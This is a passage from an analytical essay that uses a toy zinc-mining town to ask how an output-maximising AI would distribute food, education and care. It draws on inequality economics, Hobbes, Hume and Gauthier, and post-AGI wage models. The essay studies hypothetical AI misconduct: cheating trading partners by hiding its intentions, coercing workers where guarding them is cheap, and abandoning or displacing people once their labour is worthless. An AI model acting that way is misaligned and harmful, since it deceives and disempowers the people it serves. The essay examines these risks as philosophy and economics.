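which is no more than 14 if b is at least 4. If two families have 10 kilos between them, equal shares send both children to school, while ten and nothing sends one. But if they have only 6 kilos between them, equal shares send neither and six and nothing sends one. Galor (2011), in *Inequality, Human Capital Formation and the Process of Development*, confirms that the argument can turn round in this way in a sufficiently poor economy, where only the rich can afford to educate anyone. Unschooled parents also leave less to their children, so the effects can persist for generations.

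Economists have used this as a selfish argument for sharing wealth. The argument is weaker for a machine that runs the town's stores, because the machine could lend the school fee at 10% and make sure it was repaid. Both children would go to school, but the gap between the families would remain and the poorer child would start work in debt. If the machine could collect only a 50% tax, it would get back 7 kilos on a fee of 10, so it wouldn't pay for the schooling, even though the town as a whole would gain.

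Loans don't remove every barrier to poor children's education. Galor observes that even free public schooling leaves these children behind, because their families need the wages they could earn, and because richer parents can give more help at home and choose where to live based on the schools. A machine designed to get every able child trained might therefore have to raise poor families' living standards as well as pay the fees. It would stop raising them when doing so no longer improved the child's work.

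Children in Galor and Zeira's model all have the same ability. If abilities differ, inequality also wastes talent. Suppose a school has one place left, and an education would raise a rich child's output by 12 kilos and a poor child's by 20. The rich child gets the place because the family can pay, but the machine would give it to the poor child. Its reasoning here is close to equality of opportunity, the idea that people with the same ability should have the same chances whatever their parents own. But if the poor child would produce only 11 more kilos, the machine would without regret give the place to the rich child.

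Much the same is true of health care. The machine has reason to keep miners well. It also has reason to treat Cora's tuberculosis, because infections spread, but no reason to treat her arthritis.

How much the machine would educate people depends on what it needs them to do. Galor describes industrialists who supported schooling because they needed skilled workers, and landowners who opposed it because educated labourers could leave. A machine would similarly have reason to support schooling if it needed engineers, and to oppose it if it needed manual labourers who would use their education to find work elsewhere.

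### Okun's leaky bucket

Redistribution also loses some of the money it moves. In a 1975 book, the economist Arthur Okun compared it to carrying water in a leaky bucket. The Incidental Economist's *Okun’s leaky-bucket experiment* recounts that he asked readers to imagine taking money from the richest twentieth of American families and giving it to the poorest fifth, who averaged about $5,000 after tax in 1974. He asked how much could leak away before they would stop the transfer. Some is lost to administration, and more is lost because people on both sides of the transfer may work or save less. Equitable Growth's *Today’s big U.S. economic trade-off isn’t equality or efficiency* quotes Okun: "We can't have our cake of market efficiency and share it equally."

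Okun's readers could disagree because the answer depended on how much they valued equality. For an AI without a conscience, the production curves settle it. If a fraction ℓ leaks away, a transfer from a rich worker to a poor one is worth making only if

(1 − ℓ) f′(poor) > f′(rich).

The two √r workers again start with nine units of food and one. The poor worker's marginal product is three times the rich one's, so the machine would begin a transfer even if almost two thirds of the food were lost on the way. As the shares draw closer, it accepts only smaller losses. If one fifth is lost, it stops when the rich worker has 5.7 units and the poor one 3.6. Total output has then risen from 4 to 4.3, and narrowing the remaining gap would lower it. The machine wouldn't transfer any food to Cora, even if none were lost on the way.

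In these curves, a miner's zinc output depends only on how much food she gets. But people also decide how hard to work, and a miner who gets the same dinner whether or not she digs may choose not to dig. A machine that needs willing workers must therefore let pay vary with output, which favours unequal shares even among people with identical abilities. Unequal pay may also reduce output, however, if workers think it unfair and work less.

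But not every kind of inequality provides an incentive. Galor points out that a gap between skilled and unskilled wages encourages people to get an education, whereas a gap in inherited wealth doesn't make schooling more worthwhile. A machine that took this into account would tolerate large differences in pay while making sure that poor children could reach the better-paid jobs. It might still let rich parents pass on some of their wealth if being able to do so made them work harder.

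An older argument for inequality was that the rich save more, so giving them more of the income builds up a country's machinery faster. Galor thinks this mattered early in industrialisation, and that equality became more useful once growth depended on skills. An AI that owned the town's stores wouldn't need rich people to save, because it could do the saving itself.

### What happens to unequal countries

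Whether wider sharing raises output overall depends on which of these effects is larger, and economists have tried to find out by studying countries' growth. They usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if everyone has the same income to 100 if one person has all of it.

*Income Inequality and Economic Growth* (Capretti and Tonni, 2026) pooled 531 estimates from 33 articles. On average, higher inequality was followed by slower growth, but the effect was economically small. The average estimate was negative in 23 articles and positive in ten. At the extremes, one extra Gini point was associated with annual growth 0.2 percentage points lower in one article and 0.7 points higher in another. Journals had favoured statistically significant results, regardless of direction.

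Much of the disagreement comes from method. Researchers who compare different countries tend to find that inequality does more harm, while those who follow each country over time tend to find less harm or even a benefit. Comparisons between countries can mislead because unequal countries may differ from equal ones in many other ways. Studies over time can mislead too. According to Scholl and Klasen, whose 2019 article Capretti and Tonni include, the benefit found in the early studies came largely from Eastern Europe in the 1990s, where inequality rose after the Soviet collapse and the economic recovery that followed had other causes.

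*Inequality and Economic Growth* (Brueckner and Lederman, 2018) tests Galor and Zeira's theory most directly, by letting the effect of inequality vary with a country's income. A one-point rise in the Gini coefficient is associated with long-run income about 4% higher in a country with an income of $1,000 a head, and about 6% lower in one with $12,000. The effect changes sign at around $3,000. Schooling follows the same pattern, as we would expect if a small amount of savings decided who could pay the fee.

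Capretti and Tonni find nearly the reverse: inequality does more harm in developing countries and less harm, or even some good, in rich ones. Two earlier literature reviews also found it more harmful in poor countries. But Capretti and Tonni average across articles, which can blur a relationship that changes sign with income. Brueckner and Lederman's own article, for example, enters the pool with a positive average. Their method has limits too. Because growth also affects inequality, Brueckner and Lederman estimated that effect, subtracted it and used the inequality left over, which works only if nothing else affects both inequality and growth. They concede that they may have found a correlation, and that their method isn't suited to cases where taxes or social policies change the distribution, which would include a machine handing out food.

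Studies of where in the distribution inequality lies are more useful for the zinc town. Among those Capretti and Tonni review, Voitchovsky (2005) found that inequality near the top could help growth while inequality near the bottom hurt it. Marrero and Servén found no direct effect of inequality, but a large harmful effect of the poverty that goes with it. These results are also only correlations, but they are what we would expect from the marginal product rule. A Gini coefficient rises both when a mine owner gets richer and when a miner becomes too poor to give his children breakfast. An output-maximiser has reason to mind the second change but hardly any to mind the first. The country evidence therefore gives it some reason to fight poverty among people who work or will work, but little reason to care about equality as such.

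### People and pleasures that produce nothing

An output-maximiser would be fair in some ways that people often aren't. Two miners with the same production curve would get the same dinner, and a gifted child would get the school place whoever her parents were. This impartiality has limits, because finding out what each person can do takes effort. If testing every child would reduce total output, the machine might instead judge them by the average for their village or sex, and some able children would lose their chance.

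An output-maximiser responds to need only when that need limits production. Suppose a miner loses the use of his legs but could still run the ore sorter if he had a ramp. The machine builds the ramp if his sorting will add more to output than building it takes away. It won't build one for a retired miner who also uses a wheelchair and wants to visit friends. People whose disabilities prevent them from working are in Cora's position, as are children who will never be able to work. Making the town richer wouldn't help them. More food would bring hungry workers above the minimum and spread the shares more evenly, but a person who can't work has a marginal product of zero however much food there is.

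Past work doesn't earn anyone a larger share either. The machine would consider Cora's thirty years underground only if failing to reward her for them made younger miners dig less, and the production curves here include no such effect.

An output-maximiser would give even the workers it favours only what raises output. It would give a miner painkillers if the pain slowed her work, but not if it only spoiled her evenings. It would not give Ada a tenth bowl if the only benefit were that she enjoyed her dinner.

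## Whether self-interest can give reasons for fairness

The machine won't give Ada a tenth bowl because she would enjoy it, but it might if she refuses to dig until she gets one. Some philosophers base fairness on this power to withhold cooperation. They argue that people who gain from one another's cooperation, and can withdraw their own, do best by agreeing on fair rules and keeping them. If they are right, even a machine that wants only zinc may have a reason to be fair.

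### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defines injustice as failing to keep a covenant, an agreement in which one side trusts the other to do its part later. He then imagines an opponent, the Foole, who accepts that breaking agreements is called injustice but asks why people shouldn't break one when doing so benefits them, especially if the gain would make them strong enough to ignore everyone else.

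Suppose the zinc machine promises the town a drill in return for 100 kilos of zinc, and the town delivers the zinc first. The machine already has the zinc and would get more use from the drill elsewhere, so the Foole would keep the drill.

Hobbes replies that where everyone is a potential enemy, nobody can survive without allies. A man who shows that he thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can join or stay in a group only if its members misjudge him, and he can't count on that. Some cheats do prosper, but Hobbes thinks this doesn't make their choice reasonable, because they had to choose before they knew how it would turn out. Similarly, he argues that a rebel can't reasonably expect to seize a throne, and that if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

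This reasoning applies even to a cheat without a conscience, but only if he needs other people. Hobbes thought everyone does. Earlier in *Leviathan*, he argues that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others who are in the same danger.

He also considers someone for whom this isn't true. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, he writes that a man of "power irresistible" would have had no reason not to rule everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes is explaining God's right to rule, which he derives from God's power rather than from God's creation of people or goodness to them. A machine that no alliance of people could harm would be in the same position. It might still hand over the drill so the town would trust it next time, but only if that trust would bring in more zinc than the drill could elsewhere.

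### Hume's weak creatures

In *Of Justice*, a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that people have rules of justice only because the rules are useful. He supports this by imagining situations in which they would be useless. If food were unlimited, nobody would bother to claim it as property. If everyone cared as much about others as about themselves, nobody would need promises. After a shipwreck, people seize whatever will keep them alive, and a good man among violent criminals arms himself with any sword he can find. Ordinary life lies between these extremes. Goods are scarce, but work can produce more of them, and people favour themselves but can learn what they gain from treating others fairly. Philosophers call these conditions the *circumstances of justice*.

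Hume also makes justice depend on power. He imagines creatures living among us who can reason but are so weak that they could never resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment", whatever we did to them. He thinks common humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. They could own nothing, and would keep what they had only while we allowed it.

Hume says that animals are plainly in this position. He adds that Europeans imagined Native Americans were too, and abandoned both justice and humanity in dealing with them. He also says that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance and win a share of the rights. The European case suggests that people can lose the protection of justice when others merely believe them to be powerless.

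Against a much stronger AI, humans could be in the position of Hume's creatures, able to reason and complain but unable to make it regret how it treats them. They might even be worse off, because Hume's creatures can still hope for our compassion, and an AI without a conscience has none. The miners in the zinc town still have some power, because they can dig less when the machine takes more. Cora has no such power, and the miners would lose theirs if their work stopped being useful to the machine.

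Hume's account of justice also gives little support to equal shares. He wants the law to secure what people produce by their own work so that they will keep producing. Olson's stationary bandit leaves farmers part of the harvest for much the same reason. Hume admits that when we depart from equality "we rob the poor of more satisfaction than we add to the rich". But he thinks that differences in skill and effort would soon upset equal shares, and that only a tyranny could restore them.

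### Gauthier's agreement

*Morals by Agreement* (1986), by the philosopher David Gauthier, is the most developed modern attempt to answer the Foole. Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people who care nothing for one another would still have reason to accept moral limits. Margaret Moore observes that if he could show that moral rules further our interests, he could easily explain why we should follow them.

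The difficulty is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two traders can each keep or break a deal. If both keep it, each gains 3 kilos of zinc, and if both break it, each gains 1. If only one breaks it, that trader gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Whatever the other trader does, breaking the deal brings in one more kilo. So if both traders do what is best for themselves, each gains 1 kilo when they could have had 3.

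Gauthier's solution is for people to change what kind of agent they are. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever pays best in each deal. A *constrained maximiser* keeps fair deals with people it expects to keep theirs, even when cheating would pay more, and won't deal with known cheats. In a town of constrained maximisers who always recognise one another, everyone gains 3 kilos a deal. If a straightforward maximiser arrives, it gains 4 kilos from anyone it fools and 1 from anyone who sees through it. With p as the chance that a trader sees through it, its average gain is

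4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p,

which is less than 3 if p is more than one third.

The argument therefore works only if people can see, at least roughly, what others are disposed to do. Gauthier called people "translucent", because we judge one another's characters fairly reliably but not perfectly. An AI might be harder to judge, and if it could fool people nine times out of ten, it would gain 3.7 kilos a deal by being a cheat. It might instead be easier to judge, if engineers could inspect its workings and predict what it would do.

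Even if the machine's disposition is visible, the Foole can still ask why it should hand over the drill once the town's zinc is in the store. Gauthier says that if it was rational to become an agent that keeps such deals, it is rational to keep this one, but many philosophers doubt that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* entry, Michael Moehler argues that Gauthier has put morality into his account of rationality instead of deriving morality from it. Jean Hampton raised a related problem for Hobbes, which is that whatever keeps people from cooperating before an agreement, whether greed, fear or calculation, will still be there afterwards.

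Constrained maximisers also need to know which deals are fair. Gauthier's rule is *minimax relative concession*. Each person starts from the most they could get without driving the others away, and their relative concession is

(most they could get − what they get) / (most they could get − what they would have with no deal).

The fair deal is the one that makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible.

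Suppose Ada and Bram dig zinc for themselves. Alone, Ada digs 10 kilos and Bram digs 4, but together they dig 26, so cooperation adds 12. Bram would leave if he got less than 4, so Ada could get at most 22. For the same reason, Bram could get at most 16. If they split the zinc 19 to 7, Ada gives up 3 of the 12 kilos she could have gained, or one quarter, and Bram gives up 9, or three quarters. If they split it 16 to 10, each gives up half. Any other split would make one of them give up more than half, so this is the fair deal.

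Gauthier's division, 16 kilos for Ada and 10 for Bram, lies between equal shares of 13 each and shares in proportion to what they dig alone, about 18.6 and 7.4. In 2013 he stopped treating the problem as a bargain and described people as looking for an outcome in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. His later rule makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. Ada and Bram would still get 16 and 10, each making half of their possible gain.

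Cora adds nothing to the 26 kilos. Ada and Bram would lose nothing by leaving her out, so the most she could get is zero.

### Bargaining by threat

Now suppose Ada can flood part of Bram's shaft, so that without a deal he would dig only 2 kilos. Cooperation would then add 14 kilos, and the same rule would give Ada 17 and Bram 9. Ada would get one kilo more than before because she could damage Bram's shaft.

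The political philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" was a conception of justice. He asked what principles people would choose if nobody knew their place in society or their natural abilities. Someone who does not know whether they are Ada, Bram or Cora has no threat to bargain with and has good reason to worry that they are Cora.

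Gauthier also wants to keep threats out of the bargain, but he can't assume that people already care about fairness. He borrows a condition from John Locke, the *Lockean proviso*, under which nobody may bring to the bargain an advantage they gained by making others worse off. Under this condition, Bram's figure would stay at 4 kilos. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, explains the self-interested reason for accepting it. People who agree to bad terms out of desperation will keep them only under force, and using force takes resources, so the strong may do better by offering terms that the weak will keep willingly.

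How good a reason this is depends on how many resources coercion takes. If a willing miner brought the machine 16 kilos and a coerced one brought it 20, the machine would coerce miners whenever guarding one took less than the equivalent of 4 kilos. An AI that could watch every shaft using few resources would have little reason to follow the proviso. And the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a bargain free of past coercion leaves differences in talent, which can lead to domination again.

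Contractarians can also reply that if rules of justice are supposed to benefit everyone who keeps them, the strong must do at least as well with the rules as without them, so the rules have to take some account of power. Rawls can answer that his people also want to live justly with others, and don't need to gain from every rule. But that answer assumes people with a conscience. A zinc machine knows what it is and has no motive to choose as though it didn't. Rawls's objection can show that a bargain is unjust without giving the machine any reason to refuse it. As Cook notes, Rawls, like Hume, also starts from people who are roughly equal in body and mind, so his theory wasn't designed for the relation between people and a far stronger machine.

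### People with nothing to offer

An agreement of this kind can leave out people who can't understand or make agreements, such as small children and people with severe dementia. It can also leave out people like Cora, who can make agreements but have nothing that the rest want. According to Cook, Gauthier's theory excludes disabled people, the poor and the frail elderly, among others, if they can't contribute. Gauthier accepted this, and thought that where the theory conflicts with our moral convictions, the convictions may be wrong. Cook finds the conclusion offensive but says our neglect of the poor and the severely disabled suggests that Gauthier was being honest about how people behave. The philosopher Eva Kittay adds that such agreements tend to neglect carers, whose own needs are greater because other people depend on them.

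Contractarians have tried several ways to include these people. Lawrence Becker argues that many disabled people could contribute if others provided rehabilitation or suitable working conditions, and that everyone would gain from this. The machine had the same reason to build a ramp for the miner who could run the ore sorter. For people who can't contribute, Becker proposes insurance. If one miner in ten will need care costing 20 kilos of zinc a year, each can pay 2 kilos a year for cover. But this works only if the miners don't know who will need care. Cora already needs it, and a young miner in perfect health would rather keep his 2 kilos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection, and Gauthier can't easily answer it, because his bargainers, unlike Rawls's, know who they are.

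Peter Vanderschraaf starts from the fact that nearly everyone is sometimes productive and sometimes not. A miner could feed Cora now because he expects younger miners to feed him when he is old. Cook objects that if people needn't contribute to receive, it becomes hard to say where the agreement ends. A more serious problem arises if a machine controls the food, because the machine won't grow old. It would support the arrangement only if miners dug more because they knew someone would look after them later.

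Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that people who depend on others for care can contribute by choosing to trust them, which output figures don't measure. Widespread trust makes agreements cheaper to enforce. An AI without a conscience would value that trust by how much it saved on guards.

The reply that could help Cora most relies on other people's affection. In an example based on Andrew Cohen's work, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts duties to his dog, Rosko. Christopher Morris similarly suggests that people could refuse to cooperate with anyone who mistreats those too weak to bargain. Cook replies that people would have to be very altruistic to give up the gains from cooperation for someone else's sake, so self-interest no longer explains the whole agreement. The weak would also have standing only because others cared about them. Both points are fair criticisms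 of a theory that tries to derive morality from self-interest. But the machine would still have an entirely selfish reason to treat Cora well, and only the people who refuse to work for it would need a conscience.

### Acting fairly and being fair

Hobbes distinguished a just man from one who is merely "guiltless". The just man takes care that all his actions are just. An unjust man may also keep his agreements, out of fear or for gain, but he remains unjust. If the machine delivers the drill so that the town will sell to it again, it is guiltless in Hobbes's sense but not just.

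Nicholas Southwood makes a similar objection to contractarians. Someone who breaks one of Gauthier's agreements has misjudged his own interests, so he may have reason to be angry with himself, but the theory gives him no reason to feel guilty about the person he cheated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that other people's concerns do enter the theory, through the proviso and the terms they are willing to accept. It adds that Immanuel Kant's moral theory, which bases moral motives on reason, seems open to the same objection. Gauthier also expected that people who lived under fair agreements would come to value them. This may well be true of people, but a machine whose only final value is zinc can't come to value anything else for its own sake.

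The difference matters in practice because the gains and risks of cheating change. In the trading example, if others see through a cheating machine half the time, it gains 2.5 kilos a deal, less than it would by being honest. If it learns to hide its intentions and they see through it only one time in five, it gains 3.4 kilos, more than it would by being honest. A person who cares about fairness has a reason to keep the deal in both cases. Building the machine as a permanent constrained maximiser would solve this problem for its trading partners, but it wouldn't help Cora, who isn't one of them.

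### Dividing things among other people

Gauthier's bargainers share out what they have produced together. The zinc machine is more like a judge, because it decides how much rice other people get. Hobbes says that anyone trusted to settle a dispute must treat the parties equally, because people who expect a biased decision will fight instead. If the parties can neither divide a thing nor share it, they should draw lots for it. He also says that nobody should judge a case if he would profit more from one side's victory, because that profit is a bribe, even if he can't avoid it. The machine is bribed in this sense at every meal, because it gets zinc from Ada's dinner but not from Cora's.

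Hobbes's reasoning would still make the machine impartial in some disputes. If two equally good miners would fight over the only drill, the machine would lose no zinc by drawing lots and might lose a lot if they fought. Hobbes also observes that people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so the machine would have to consider which terms they would refuse, even if it thought they were mistaken. But this gives it a reason to be fair only to people who would cause trouble if it weren't.

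The rice shows how much difference leverage can make. With twelve bowls, the machine did best by giving Ada nine and Bram three, which brought in 39 kilos of zinc. Suppose that Bram threatens to stop digging unless he gets more. Without him, the machine would have only Ada's 27 kilos. If it gives him b bowls, where b is at least three, it gets

12 + 3(12 − b) = 48 − 3b,

which is more than 27 as long as b is less than seven. Bram could therefore get six bowls if he bargained well. That happens to be his share under equal outcomes, which gave him extra rice because of his illness. But the machine would be giving it to him because of his threat, and a healthy man who could make the same threat would get the same amount.

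A fair judge needs a reason to respect each person's claim, but bargaining gives the machine such a reason only when that person can make it lose zinc. If Cora could burn down the food store, the machine would have a reason to feed her, much as some rulers have extended the vote under threat of revolt, but it would have a reason to lock her up instead if that used less zinc.

Ada could also help Cora by refusing to dig unless Cora gets three bowls. If the machine takes those bowls from Ada's nine, Ada digs 18 kilos and Bram digs 12, for a total of 30. If it refuses and Ada stops, it gets only Bram's 12. So it will feed Cora if it believes Ada would really stop. Ada would give up a third of her food, and Gauthier's theory gives her no self-interested reason to do so.

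## What happens when human work loses its value to the AI

Ada's threat to stop digging works only while the machine has no better use for her rice. Suppose it acquires a digger that runs on rice alcohol. The machine still has twelve bowls of rice a day. Each bowl yields 3 kilos of zinc if Ada eats it, or 4 if it is one of the first three Bram eats. The best division now depends on how much zinc the digger produces per bowl.

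| Zinc per bowl of fuel | Ada | Bram | Cora | Digger | Zinc per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 39 kg |
| 3.5 kg | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 43.5 kg |
| 5 kg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 60 kg |

A poor digger doesn't change how the machine divides the rice. A better one gets Ada's food before Bram's, although she digs more than twice as much as he does, because the machine considers only what each bowl adds. Once the digger gets more than 4 kilos out of a bowl, the machine does best by feeding none of the people. A strike can't help Ada or Cora then, because Ada's rice is worth more to the machine than her work. Since all three people get nothing, the division satisfies the standard of equal outcomes, but it fails the standard of priority to the worst off, because any bowl would do one of them some good.

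The machine's reasons to educate children, treat sick miners and keep its tax moderate disappear in the same way, because they all depend on people mining zinc.

### Trade that benefits both sides but doesn't feed both

Thompson suggested that an AI better than people at mining might still leave the mining to them. That argument relies on *comparative advantage*, the principle that a party worse at every task can still gain from trade by doing the work for which it gives up the least other output.

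Suppose an AI's robot can dig 12 kilos of zinc an hour or mend 4 carts, while Ada can dig 1 kilo an hour or mend 1 cart. The robot is better at both jobs, but it gives up 3 kilos of digging for every cart it mends, and Ada gives up only 1. If the AI pays her 2 kilos a cart, the robot can keep digging, the AI gains a kilo on each cart, and Ada earns twice what she could have dug.

The machine won't pay more than 3 kilos a cart, which comes to 24 kilos for an eight-hour day. The principle doesn't ensure that Ada can live on that. Suppose her hut and the crops she eats take up a field, and that solar panels on the field would power another robot that brought in 30 kilos a day. Every hour of trade with Ada benefits both sides, but the machine would lose 6 kilos a day by letting her stay, even if she mended carts in return for only the use of the field.

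In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not leave Earth its sunlight just because the rest of the solar system offers so much more. Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune, such as Bernard Arnault's, is $77, and Arnault won't give someone $77 just because he can easily afford it. Nor could a stranger count on selling him a cookie for $77, even if he would enjoy it that much, because he can buy cookies for less elsewhere. To trade their work for Earth's sunlight, people would have to use that light to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could produce with it. Yudkowsky adds that the usual arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that everyone's labour will continue to exist.

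The comparison with Arnault fits an AI whose λ is exactly zero. If λ were even slightly above zero, the fact that sparing Earth takes so few resources would matter a great deal.

It also matters who owns the field. If Ada owned it and the machine respected her ownership, she could rent it out for up to 30 kilos a day and live better than she could by mending carts. People who have only their work to sell are in danger, and so is everyone else if the machine can take the land. This reverses the hiring rule in the village with gardens, where the machine preferred workers with their own food because it could pay them less. Now it has no work for them and wants only their gardens.

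Scarce machinery can lower wages too. Suppose Ada can dig 5 kilos of zinc a day with a pick and 30 with a power drill, so she would pay up to 25 kilos a day to rent a drill. A robot with the same drill digs 60 kilos a day and takes 5 to run, so the AI would pay up to 55. The AI outbids Ada, and she goes back to her pick. Making more drills doesn't help her as long as investing zinc in robots and their drills earns more per kilo than investing it in a drill for her. She would be poorer than before the robots came, even though the town would be much richer.

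A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that comparative advantage shows who should do which task but not what anyone is paid. According to the comment, about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet today, even though comparative advantage applies to them too.

### When the AI has better things to do

Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a much-debated blog post, argues that people could still have well-paid work even if AI becomes better than them at everything. In its example, a doctor's appointment is worth $1,000 to the patient with an AI and $200 with a human. The computing power the AI would need could earn $2,000 in electrical engineering, so it is used there instead, and the human doctor sees the patient.

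How much she can charge depends on the price of computing. If an AI appointment costs p dollars and hers costs w, the patient gains 1,000 − p from the AI and 200 − w from her. She gets the work only if

w ≤ p − 800.

If the computing costs $2,000, the doctor can charge the full $200 that her appointment is worth. At $900, she can charge only $100. Below $800, the patient would choose the AI even if the doctor worked for nothing. Her living therefore depends on computing staying expensive as its supply grows. Noahpinion predicts that it will, because a society with more AI is richer and finds more valuable things for AI to do.

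According to the post, this depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people. Chips may be such a limit, since the cost of a new chip factory has doubled about every four years. Energy isn't, because people need it too. If making more AI took only more energy, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. Something similar happened to horses when motor vehicles arrived. Their feed was getting cheaper, but they took up urban land and people's time, which had become more valuable for other uses. In an introduction to a later repost, Noahpinion therefore favours laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

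People would be in a stronger position if there were still an essential task only they could do. Suppose robots do all the digging, but the mine needs one human safety inspector for every 100 kilos it produces a day. With three inspectors it produces 300 kilos, however many robots the machine owns. The machine would pay almost 100 kilos a day for a fourth, so it would feed and train inspectors very well. It would have no such reason to feed anyone who couldn't do the job, and the inspectors' high pay would give it a strong reason to build a robot that could.

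A preference for human company might last longer. Many people would rather have a human nurse or teacher, even if a machine were more skilled. The zinc machine has no such preference, so these workers would have to live on what other people could pay. A nurse and a teacher can exchange services, but somebody still has to get food from whoever controls the land.

### Wages when machines can do all the work

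Economists have begun to model an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every kind of work people do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do all valuable work given enough computing power, that computing power grows without limit, and that competitive markets pay everyone their marginal product.

Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, which doesn't. Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. If only people did an essential task, its output would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, until automating it was worth almost any amount of computing power. Some supplementary work may stay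 with people permanently.

When all work is bottleneck work, output settles into a simple form:

Y = A(Q + H).

Q is the available computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate everything people do, and A is what one unit of computing power adds to output. A worker whose job would take 10 units to replicate earns 10A. Suppose a hundred people each do such a job, so that H is 1,000. When Q is 1,000, they receive half of all income. When Q reaches a million, they receive about 0.1%, though each of them still earns 10A. People in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replicate their work, since otherwise computers would do those jobs too.

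In Restrepo's model, the price of computing power levels off at A, whereas Noahpinion predicts that it will keep rising. If the model is right, a human doctor's pay can't rise above a certain level, however rich her patients become.

Restrepo also finds that workers' total pay never falls below its level before AGI. A small group of workers, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, could set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they did before. If that were more than they earn outside the zone, moving them there would raise total output, which can't happen if markets already use everyone as productively as possible. Some workers may still lose, and the way automation arrives affects how many. If computing power limits automation, wages adjust gradually. If the limit is knowing how to automate each job, people whose jobs remain can earn very high wages for a while and then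 lose much of their pay at once.

The zone needs land, and AI companies may bid for the same land. Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee about wages fails once other resources are scarce, although the combined income from wages and those resources would still rise. That increase would do little to help workers who own no land. A machine that controlled the whole town could also refuse to allow the zone. The model also counts what people add to output without subtracting what it takes to keep them alive, as do the simplest examples of comparative advantage.

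Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts land into the calculation. It uses a standard formula for output,

Y = A LᵃKᵇWᶜ, with a + b + c = 1,

where A now stands for technology, L is labour, including AI workers, K is machinery and W is land. The exponents are the shares of income that go to each. If labour and machinery both grow m times while land and technology stay the same, wages change by a factor of m⁻ᶜ. The size of c therefore matters a great deal. If land and other natural resources receive 5% of income, a millionfold increase in workers and machines only halves wages, and doubling A would restore them. If they receive 30%, the same increase cuts wages by about 98%.

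Epoch AI expects technology to keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives, but not forever, because physical limits will eventually slow innovation. In the past, wages couldn't stay below what people needed to eat, because workers starved and the resulting labor shortage pushed wages back up. With AI workers, the floor is the cost of the energy a machine needs. Epoch AI puts the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at one in three within twenty years and two in three within a hundred, though it calls the underlying argument plausible but not airtight. It adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

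In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel concentrate on who would own the machines. Until now, accumulating machinery has tended to raise wages, because extra machines are of little use without more people to operate them. Once robots can operate the machines, the share of income that goes to the owners of the machines and robots approaches 100%, even if wages remain high. Trammell and Patel assume that machines become abundant and can make everything people want, or a close substitute. They estimate that natural resources receive about 5% of income today, which suggests that it may be a long time before land holds wages down, though they expect that share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world.

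Ownership is far less equal than pay. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, and the poorer half hold about 1% of shares in public companies. Trammell suggests that income inequality could settle at a Gini coefficient of around 95, on a scale of 0 to 100, even if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 63. Rich people usually save more and earn better returns, which would widen the gap further.

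Automation could also make redistribution easier. Okun's bucket leaks partly because people work less when taxes take more of their earnings, and that loss hardly matters when robots do the work. But taxing capital would slow growth, and owners could quickly build their next factories in a country with lower taxes. Trammell therefore thinks governments would have to coordinate their taxes. A commenter on the essay objects that AIs, with their better information, would probably end up owning the capital. The zinc machine already owns the capital and does not aim to share it, so it would not redistribute wealth even if doing so were easier.

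### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) extend the argument to governments and companies in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring them taxes or profits and can affect whether they stay in power. A state that taxes workers gains from schools, roads and honest courts. A technology company offers free meals and laundry because its programmers could leave. If AI does the work instead, these investments no longer bring a return, much as some states have neglected their people because their money came from oil.

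This also weakens the hope that jobs would survive because people prefer human service. Parents may still want human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has no economic reason to fund the school. Companies might not need ordinary customers either. Their owners could trade land, energy and robots with one another and use them for their own projects, such as settling Mars.

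*The benevolence of the butcher*, an online essay, describes the same change. Machinery has so far multiplied the value of each worker's labour, but this would not help workers whose labour was worth nothing, since "a thousand times zero is zero". If ten thousand people owned all the robots, they could prosper by trading among themselves. Everyone else would gain nothing by striking, because nobody would want their work, and a robot army would not refuse to fire on them if they rioted. Most people would then be in much the same position as Hume's weak creatures.

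Critics doubt the comparison with oil. A LessWrong commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* says that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. Frankel (2026) argues in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* that experience in countries including Norway, Chile and Australia doesn't support the idea that oil and gas necessarily crowd out manufacturing. But Drago and Laine focus mainly on what rulers gain from looking after people, which could change even if manufacturing thrived.

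The commenter also thinks the scenario assumes that AI will stop improving once it can do every job but before it becomes dangerous. That is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but it doesn't give people a reason to expect better treatment, since they would pose even less of a threat to a more dangerous AI.

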